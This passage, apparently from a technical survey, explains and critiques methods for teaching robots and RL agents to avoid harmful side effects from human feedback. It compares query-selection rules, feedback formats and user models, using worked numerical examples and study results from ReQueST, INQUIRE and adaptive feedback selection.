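*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Contractors first explored the arena to provide data for the environment model. A contractor then watched generated clips and drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was.

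| Work | Amount | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 15,000 runs | 160 hours |
| Rating clips made with random actions | 500 clips | 8 hours |
| Rating clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward | 200 clips | 2 hours |

Labeling took 10 of the 170 hours, or 6%. Based on the totals, each clip took an average of 51 seconds to label, although Rahtz and colleagues also give a figure of about 90 seconds. Each clip lasted less than a second at normal speed, but its curve provided dozens of labels. The 10 hours yielded about 25,000 values, or one every 1.4 seconds, compared with the 5 seconds assumed for a separate state label.

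In the version with the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average. Contractors sometimes fell off while exploring, which was the main obstacle to eliminating unsafe events. Rahtz and colleagues also trained a model without the runs that included falls, and the final agent was about as safe. The contractors had rated moments close to the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to stay away without having seen a fall.

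For a household robot, the 160 hours of exploration would be hard to justify just to learn about one vase. They might be worthwhile if the same model could help teach many tasks, or if the harm were too serious to allow even once.

### Choosing a run and marking its parts

*Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum) combines coarse selection with fine labels. The learner chooses a whole run, and the human divides it into good and bad parts. If the robot breaks a vase at step 33 of a 70-step run, the annotator can label all 70 states by placing two marks around that step. The annotator also sees each action in context, which can make it easier to judge than an isolated state.

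The learner starts with many reward functions consistent with the labels so far. It computes the best policy for several of them and uses these policies to generate candidate runs. For each step of a run, it estimates how much a "good" or "bad" label would change its beliefs, weighting each change by the probability of that label. It adds up these estimates and shows the human the run with the highest total.

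A learner could instead build a run by picking the most informative action at every step, but the robot might then move back and forth in a way that makes no sense to a person. Runs generated from a single reward function look more purposeful. Cui and Niekum report that, in simulations, their method compared well with random selection and earlier methods in both the resulting policy's performance and the amount of labeling needed.

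The method discounts later steps, because their estimates depend on guesses about the labels of earlier ones. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before it, so step 33 has only about 3% of the weight of step 1. The method would rarely choose a long run with one informative moment near the end unless the designer reduced this discount. The method also defines "good" as optimal, not just acceptable. An owner teaching the robot about side effects would therefore have to mark a needless but harmless detour as bad, unless the designer changed what the labels mean.

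### Harms the learner does not suspect

Selecting for uncertainty fails when the learner is confident and wrong. Suppose all the labels so far concern vases, and the learner predicts that knocking over a cat's water bowl is harmless. Its predicted penalty for the bowl is low and varies little, so TraCeS doesn't request a label. The robot may tip over the bowl on every run without an annotator ever seeing it.

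ReQueST partly addresses this problem by showing annotators runs with high predicted reward. If the quickest route goes through the bowl, the owner may be shown that route because the learner predicts a high reward for it. In the trap task, the learner at first predicted high rewards for positions beyond the goal as well. ReQueST sent those positions for labeling, and the labels corrected the mistake. However, leaving out the high-reward queries didn't noticeably reduce the learner's accuracy in that task, so the evidence that they are necessary is weak.

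A simpler safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen behavior. Whole runs suit this well because each one covers many steps. Suppose the unsuspected harm occurs independently in 1 step in 1,000. At the assumed 35 seconds per run, an annotator could review 20 random runs in about 12 minutes, with a 75% chance that at least one includes the harm. Labeling 140 random states would take the same time but have only a 13% chance of including it. If the annotator rejects a run, they could label its individual states to investigate further.

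Low and colleagues' ablation suggests that reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen runs need not reduce performance much, since choosing every run at random was good enough on most tasks. In the study by Rahtz and colleagues, 500 of the 700 clips came from random actions. Neither study tested how much of the budget to reserve.

### Selected labels as a biased sample

Labels on selected behavior are also misleading about how common harm is. If a learner sends annotators only states with even odds of being harmful, annotators will reject half of them, even in a room where 1 step in 100 is harmful.

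This can distort a penalty learned from copied verdicts. In the earlier example of RLSF, the owner accepted three of the ten runs near the vase and all ten that stayed away, so the open floor received an estimate of 0.65 and no penalty. Suppose a selection rule sends the owner all ten runs near the vase but only two of the others. The open floor then appears in five accepted runs and seven rejected ones. Its estimate falls to 0.42, so RLSF penalizes driving anywhere in the room.

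Weighting the labels can correct this if the learner selects runs at random with known probabilities. If each run that stayed away had a 20% chance of being selected, each selected one should count five times. The two selected runs then stand for ten, and the estimate returns to 0.65. Weighting doesn't work if the rule always takes the runs with the highest scores, because the others have no chance of being selected. Choosing some runs at random from the full set gives every run some chance.

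TraCeS is less vulnerable to this problem because it predicts each verdict from the contents of the whole run. Selecting more runs near the vase makes them more common in the training data but doesn't change whether the owner would accept them. The learner may still predict poorly for the kinds of run it rarely selects.

### Similar questions in one batch

Annotators usually label several runs in one sitting, and the runs with the highest scores are often nearly identical. Suppose the minimum safe distance in the corridor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 meters. Uncertainty is greatest near the middle, so the learner might send ten questions about starts close to 5 meters. The answers would nearly always agree, and the safe distance could still lie anywhere in a range about 5 meters wide. Ten questions about evenly spaced starts would narrow that range to 0.9 meters.

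SABRE can also waste labels in this way. It labels every action in a batch of runs that was disputed before the batch began. A first batch of 100 runs in the corridor would therefore produce 100 questions, although binary splitting could settle all 100 positions with at most seven. Bennett and colleagues note that choosing questions in a more sophisticated way could reduce the number of labels.

One remedy is to choose a run with a high score and then lower the scores of similar runs before choosing the next. This depends on a good measure of similarity. When Reddy and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, novelty queries helped at first but later wasted labels. The images were far apart by the method's measure, but people would have seen the same few digits repeatedly.

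### Difficult questions

States near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable are informative partly because they are hard to judge. If an annotator takes 20 seconds on an ambiguous state instead of 5 and gets 20% of such cases wrong, labeling these states yields about 0.8 bits per minute, slightly less than labeling random states without error. These figures are illustrative. An experiment with scripted answers would not reveal this problem because a script answers every question equally fast.

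A designer can record how long annotators take, train a model to predict the time for new questions, and choose the questions with the most predicted bits of information per minute. This would favor a fairly uncertain state that is easy to judge over a slightly more uncertain one that needs careful study. The time predictions need to be reasonably accurate, or the learner may skip a whole class of important states because a few of them once took a long time.

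Some questions have no clear answer, however long the annotator thinks. If an owner is undecided about a scuffed rug, entropy sampling will keep selecting similar cases because the predicted chance of approval stays near 50%. Disagreement between several networks is a better signal here, since it disappears once they all learn to predict 50%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people stop giving feedback once the queries the learner is uncertain about are also ambiguous to them, and they are satisfied with its model of good and bad behavior.

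Another approach is to resolve uncertainty only where a mistake could be serious. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose queries according to the potential for large errors in new situations. They report better results than standard active learning in grid worlds, simulated driving and a table-setting task. Their method also estimates when the robot has received enough demonstrations to perform a task safely, so the robot can stop asking even if it is still uncertain about some harmless details.

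## Choosing the state and the form of the question together

The selection rules so far fix the form of the question in advance and let the learner choose which states to show. A quick yes or no may be enough for routine moves, but a fragile vase may justify asking the owner for a full correction. *Adaptive feedback selection*, which Anand and Saisubramanian published in full in February 2026, chooses both the states and the form of the question. The robot first groups states by their features. Then, in each round until its budget runs out, it samples states from the groups where its predictions were wrong, picks one feedback format for all of them, and retrains its penalty function on the answers.

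### Six formats and a model of the person

| Format | What the person does | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Acceptable or severe |
| Annotated approval | Also rates each rejected action as mild or severe | Acceptable, mild or severe |
| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces an unacceptable action | The replacement as acceptable, all other actions as severe |
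| Annotated correction | Also rates the action they replaced | As for a correction, with the stated severity for that action |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two random actions | The chosen action as acceptable, the other as severe |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action, which the robot compares with its plan | The planned action as acceptable if it matches, severe if it doesn't |

The robot also needs a *user model*, which holds two numbers for each format $f$. The first, $\psi(f)$, is the probability that the person answers a request in that format. The second, $C(f)$, represents the time or mental effort that answering takes. An expert can supply these numbers, or the robot can collect them from the person beforehand. They stay the same in every state and throughout training.

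### Finding the states where the robot was wrong

The vase room has three groups: empty floor, a vase on hard floor, and a vase on carpet. The robot samples them equally in the first round. After each round, it compares the new labels with the predictions it made before seeing them.

For each sampled state, it works out what share of the four possible moves is harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. If the robot predicted that all four were harmless, its predicted shares $\hat q$ are (1, 0, 0). If the owner then rejects one of them, the observed shares $\hat p$ are (0.75, 0, 0.25). The robot measures the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

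$$D(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q) = \sum_{l} \hat p(l)\,\ln\frac{\hat p(l)}{\hat q(l)}$$

where $l$ runs over the three categories. The divergence is 0 when the shares agree. A group's weight in the next round is proportional to its average mismatch.

These shares, from an example in the article, have an infinite divergence because the robot predicted a share of zero for severe harm. To make the divergence finite, a programmer has to add a small constant to every share, and the result depends on the constant. Adding 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.61, while adding 0.001 gives 1.17.

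The shares also don't show which move is harmful. If the robot predicts that moving right breaks the vase, but the labels show that moving up does, both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25). The mismatch is then zero even though two of the four predictions are wrong. The 2024 preprint by Anand and Saisubramanian summed over actions instead of over categories, which avoids this problem.

Suppose the average mismatches after one round are 0 for empty floor, 0.6 for vases on hard floor and 0.2 for vases on carpet. The weights are then 0%, 75% and 25%. With ten states per round, the robot rounds each group's share down and takes seven states with vases on hard floor and two with vases on carpet. Every group gets at least one state, so the tenth comes from empty floor.

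### One round with two formats

The published version scores each format and picks the highest:

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f}\left[\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}\,\right]$$

Here $t$ is the current round number, $n_f$ is how often the person has answered in format $f$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero in the second term. That term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. $V_f$ is the average mismatch between the labels and the robot's predictions after retraining, measured the last time the person answered in format $f$. The article calls $V_f$ information gain, but it measures the error remaining after learning, not a reduction in uncertainty.

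Take the fifth round in the vase room, with only two formats available. The owner has answered in each of them twice, and the numbers are invented:

| Format | Chance of an answer | Cost | Leftover mismatch | First term | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Correction | 0.6 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.88 | 0.90 | 2.77 |

The robot asks for corrections in all ten states. If the owner ignores the request, which has a 40% chance of happening, the robot loses 4 units of its budget, learns nothing and asks for corrections again, because none of the numbers that distinguish the two formats have changed.

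If the owner does answer, the robot retrains. Suppose its new predictions match the labels in eight of the ten states. In the other two, the owner's corrections marked three of four moves as severe, but the robot predicts only one severe move. Each of these two states has a divergence of 0.55, so the leftover mismatch for corrections rises to 0.11. In the sixth round, corrections score 2.14 and approvals 2.45, so the robot switches to approvals. The switch is sensible here because only one move in each of the two states breaks the vase, and the corrections had wrongly marked two harmless ones.

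As printed, the algorithm subtracts a format's cost once per round, however many states the round contains. If approvals have a cost of 2, a budget of 400 units would allow 200 rounds, which would give 2,000 answers at ten states per round.

### Dividing by the leftover mismatch

If $V_f$ were information gain, it would belong in the numerator. Moving it there would give approvals a first term of 0.135 and corrections one of 0.012, and the robot would have chosen approvals in the fifth round. With $V_f$ in the denominator, the formula gives higher scores to formats whose labels the robot can fit easily. This penalizes formats with contradictory labels, but it also favors formats that teach the robot nothing.

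Both the preprint and the published version set $V_f$ to zero for every format at the start. Untried formats therefore have an infinite score if the owner might answer, so the robot has to try each of them before it can compare any. This does little damage when the owner answers promptly.

A zero later on is more serious. Suppose all ten approvals in a round concern harmless moves, and the robot predicts them correctly. The leftover mismatch is then zero and approvals get an infinite score, so the robot keeps asking questions whose answers it can already predict. Adding 0.01 to every $V_f$ makes the score finite but doesn't solve the problem, because the first term would still be 45 for approvals, compared with 1.7 for corrections.

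Formats that the owner tends to refuse cause similar trouble. Until the first answer arrives, $V_f$ and $n_f$ both stay at zero, so the score stays at its maximum. If the owner answers 10% of requests for demonstrations and each request uses 5 units, the robot will use 50 units on average to get its first answer, which is an eighth of a 400-unit budget.

The robot can also stop early, once the remaining mismatch between its predictions and the labels it has collected is below a chosen threshold in every state. In the simulations, stopping early used less of the budget and led to about as much harm as using all 400 units. But because the test relies on the collected labels, it can't reveal errors that those labels share.

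### Results in simulation

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in the vase room and two other simulated environments. In one, a robot crosses a city where driving on grass is a mild side effect and driving on grass with puddles is a severe one. In the other, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can avoid all harm by using one step to wrap the box. They used scripts to answer the questions.

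One rival method always used the format that took the least effort, and another always used the format the person was most likely to answer. A third chose the format adaptively but picked states at random. The last, from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal et al., 2023), takes into account how reliably the person uses each format. Adaptive feedback selection caused about as much harm as the best of these methods, or less, at plotted budgets of up to 2,500 units.

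The table shows the average cost of reaching the goal, at a budget of 400 units for the methods that learn:

| Method | City | Vase room | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Knows the true penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

The article concludes that the method reduces harm without substantially affecting the task. The claim about the task is hard to accept for the city, where the cost was 79% higher than for a robot that ignored side effects and 26% higher than for one that knew the true penalty. The robot may have learned to avoid some harmless squares.

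The results for adaptive feedback selection also changed between versions. In the preprint, Anand and Saisubramanian reported costs of 49.2 in the city and 63.0 in the vase room, while the other three rows were the same. In the city, the method therefore had a slightly lower cost than the robot with full knowledge, and in the vase room it had a higher cost, which is the reverse of the published result.

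The preprint also shows why a fixed sequence of formats might not work. When the robot used two formats in turn, the better order depended on the task. In the box-pushing task, demonstrations followed by corrections led to less harm on a smaller budget, while in the vase room, demonstrations worked better after corrections. Six formats can form 30 ordered pairs, too many for a designer to test with the owner of each new robot.

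The main comparison leaves out a robot that asks only for corrections. Corrections required constant supervision but were the most efficient single format, so the results don't show how much choosing the format adaptively improves on always asking for corrections.

In a test in the preprint, a robot learned from the recorded moves and eye movements of people playing the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. Its cost of reaching the goal was 1,727, compared with 61,661 for a robot that ignored side effects. Avoiding harm saves time in this game because a collision pushes the chicken back. Oddly, a robot that knew the true penalty did worse than the one that learned from players, at 3,760. The published version omits this test.

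### Thirty people and a robot arm

Two pilot studies preceded the main experiment. In the first, 12 people gave feedback to an agent in a simulated grid world. They reported that it asked intelligent questions, concentrated on critical states and improved. Anand and Saisubramanian also say that the method learned which formats these people preferred and chose formats accordingly. The second pilot, with 10 people, tested the instructions for the robot arm and led the researchers to simplify the survey and add examples of safe and harmful movements.

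In the main study, 30 people aged 18 to 72 each spent about an hour with a real robot arm. The arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to separate bins without hitting obstacles. The severity of a collision depended on what the arm was carrying and what it hit. Hitting a fragile obstacle was mild with the toy and severe with the box, while hitting a sturdy one was harmless with the toy and mild with the box.

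Participants used four formats. For approvals and rankings, they watched simulated movements on a screen. For demonstrations, they guided the arm by hand. For corrections, they first watched a simulated movement and guided the real arm only if the movement looked unsafe.

The user model came from a practice session in which participants answered four sample questions in each format, then rated how likely they would be to answer such a question and how much effort it took. The robot used these ratings as $\psi$ and $C$. The effort ratings were therefore personal impressions after four questions per format, and couldn't reflect how tiring a format would become with longer use.

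Each participant then trained the arm with four methods, in an order that varied between participants. One method always asked for demonstrations, and another chose formats adaptively but picked states at random.

| Method | Average harm penalty | Workload (1 to 7) | Perceived competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
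| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Using random states tripled the penalty, and using only demonstrations nearly tripled it. Both differences are large compared with the standard errors, so the result for random states is good evidence that the choice of states matters with real people. The evidence on formats is weaker because the fixed format was demonstrations, which had not been very effective on their own in the simulations.

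Adaptive feedback selection had an average penalty of 3.83, which is 1.17 points lower than the average for Ghosal et al.'s method, but its standard error was 1.21, so the lead is uncertain. Ghosal et al.'s method had a standard error of zero, so every participant's arm ended with a penalty of exactly 5, equal to one mild collision. The standard error for adaptive feedback selection is possible only if at least one participant's arm had a penalty of about 15.

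None of the four formats let people state how severe a collision was, so the robot couldn't have learned to choose a mild collision over a severe one.

Approvals had the lowest workload, at 2.11, and demonstrations the highest, at 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats. Among the four training methods, the only significant difference was between random states and the method by Ghosal and colleagues. The study therefore doesn't establish that adaptive feedback selection reduces workload compared with any of the other methods.

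Participants rated the adaptive arm as significantly more competent than the arms trained with demonstrations only or with random states. The results on trust are unclear. Anand and Saisubramanian report that participants had more confidence in the arm's safety after adaptive feedback selection, but they give no ratings. According to the description of the accompanying figure on the journal's website, trust fell under all four methods. The journal generated its figure descriptions with AI, so this one may be wrong.

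Participants also rated how well the robot's choices matched their own, on a scale from 1 to 7. Adaptive feedback selection averaged 3.79 for formats and 3.14 for states. The article presents these ratings as a sign that participants found the questions relevant, but both averages are below the midpoint of 4, and the ratings did not differ significantly between methods.

### Predicting the gain before asking

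Adaptive feedback selection judges a format by what happened the last time the robot used it. INQUIRE, the earlier method by Fitzgerald and colleagues, predicts how much each possible question would teach. It keeps $M$ candidate reward functions $\omega$ and works out how likely each answer $c$ would be under each of them. In bits, the expected information gain of a question is

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c}\sum_{\omega} P(c\mid\omega)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(c\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}P(c\mid\omega')}$$

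The gain is zero if all the candidates predict the same answer, so INQUIRE does not favor questions it can already answer. It treats every answer as a choice among trajectories, so it can compare demonstrations, corrections, pairwise choices and yes-or-no verdicts on the same scale.

Suppose the robot has four equally likely candidates: the owner minds broken vases only on hard floor, only on carpet, on both, or on neither. A verdict on a run that breaks a vase on carpet splits the candidates into two pairs and gives 1 bit. A demonstration in a room with a vase on each surface could show which vases the owner avoids and give 2 bits. Under the effort INQUIRE assumes for each type of question, the robot chooses a demonstration over a verdict if it gives more than 1.9 times as many bits. The robot therefore asks for the demonstration here, although the verdict would give more bits per unit of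 effort.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza, with 20 questions in each run. When all formats counted as equal effort, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to pairwise choices. On a problem without demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. On average, it learned more accurately than robots limited to one format, and more accurately than a method that always started with three demonstrations.

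INQUIRE's advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state. A second demonstration from the same state usually resembles the first, so the robot learns little from it. The best format therefore depends on the state, but INQUIRE has to start its questions from the robot's current state. Adaptive feedback selection can choose the state but does not predict what the robot will learn from the answer. A method could in principle do both, but it would need more computation.

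Callaghan (2024), a co-developer of INQUIRE, also found in a thesis that choosing among several formats made learning faster and more robust. The robot typically learned best when its reward function had the same structure as the teacher's.

### Choosing a format the person uses reliably

INQUIRE assumes that people are equally reliable in every format, and its simulated teacher answers optimally. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate a person's $\beta$, the reliability parameter from the study of feature questions, and choose the format they expect to give the most information from that person. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, a $\beta$ of 1.4 means the person picks the better option 80% of the time, and a $\beta$ of 2.9 means 95%.

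Suppose an owner gets 20% of approvals wrong but only 5% of comparisons, and that both answers to each question are equally likely. An approval then gives 0.28 bits and a comparison 0.71. If an approval takes 5 seconds and a comparison 10, comparisons give 4.3 bits per minute and approvals 3.3. A robot that treated every answer as correct would calculate 12 bits per minute for approvals and 6 for comparisons, so it would choose approvals even though they give less information per minute.

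Anand and Saisubramanian found in simulations that the method by Ghosal and colleagues caused more harm, particularly when some harm was unavoidable. They attribute this to a reward function that didn't fully capture the difference between mild and severe side effects. The comparison is partly between two ways of representing harm, so it is weaker evidence of which method chooses formats better. The scripts that gave feedback also never approved a harmful action, so modeling annotators' mistakes had little chance to help.

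### When the user model is wrong

Adaptive feedback selection assumes that answers are accurate and immediate. Its user model includes the probability that the owner will answer, but not that the answer will be wrong. A format that the owner often gets wrong therefore looks as good as a reliable one if the mistakes are consistent. Anand and Saisubramanian acknowledge that biased feedback can mislead the robot, but leave open how to detect it.

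Errors in the effort estimates can directly change which format the robot chooses. In the fifth round of the earlier example, the robot chose corrections because it estimated that each one takes 4 units of effort. If a correction actually takes 6, its score should have been 2.15 instead of 2.77, and the robot should have asked for approvals, which scored 2.40. Approvals become the better choice once a correction takes more than 5 units. The same error would make the robot budget 40 units for ten rounds of corrections that take the owner 60.

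INQUIRE is less sensitive to such errors because it divides by the logarithm of the effort. If a correction takes 50% more effort than expected, dividing by the effort itself lowers the correction's score by a third, but dividing by the logarithm lowers it by only 13% when the expected effort is 15.

Ratings are also a problem because the formula treats a 4 as twice the effort of a 2. Suppose the owner gave those ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. If the designer had numbered the same scale from 0 to 6, the 4 would be a 3 and the 2 would be a 1. The first term would then be 3.0 for approvals and 2.5 for corrections, so the robot would choose approvals even though the owner's opinion was the same. Measured times avoid this problem because they have a natural zero, but they leave out mental effort.

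A single effort value per format also leaves out the situation in which the question is asked. Perrault and Boutilier, in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, argue that people often answer more easily and accurately about their current or recent situation. In their model, the effort of answering and the errors in the answer both depend on the state. Suppose a correction in the vase room takes 3 units of effort when the owner is nearby and 9 when the owner has to come from another room, for an average of 6. A robot that uses this average asks for approvals everywhere, while a robot that used both values would ask for corrections whenever the owner was nearby.

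The choice of states can also add to the time the owner spends. Adaptive feedback selection samples states randomly within each group, so consecutive questions may concern opposite ends of the room. If the questions ask for demonstrations, the owner has to wait while the robot moves to each place.

The simulated tasks also had only two or three relevant features, which produced a handful of groups. The robot takes at least one state from each group. Ten yes-or-no features can produce 1,024 groups, and a single round of approvals would then last at least 85 minutes at 5 seconds per answer. Merging groups would shorten the round but could put harmless and harmful states together. In the preprint's tests, Anand and Saisubramanian found that more groups generally led to less harm.

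Even the real robot arm moved on a grid marked with tape, and Anand and Saisubramanian expect difficulties in continuous environments, where it is easier to get feedback on whole trajectories than on single states. None of their six feedback formats is a judgment of a whole trajectory, while all four of INQUIRE's formats concern complete trajectories. So although both methods choose the form of the question, neither can choose between a state label and a trajectory label.
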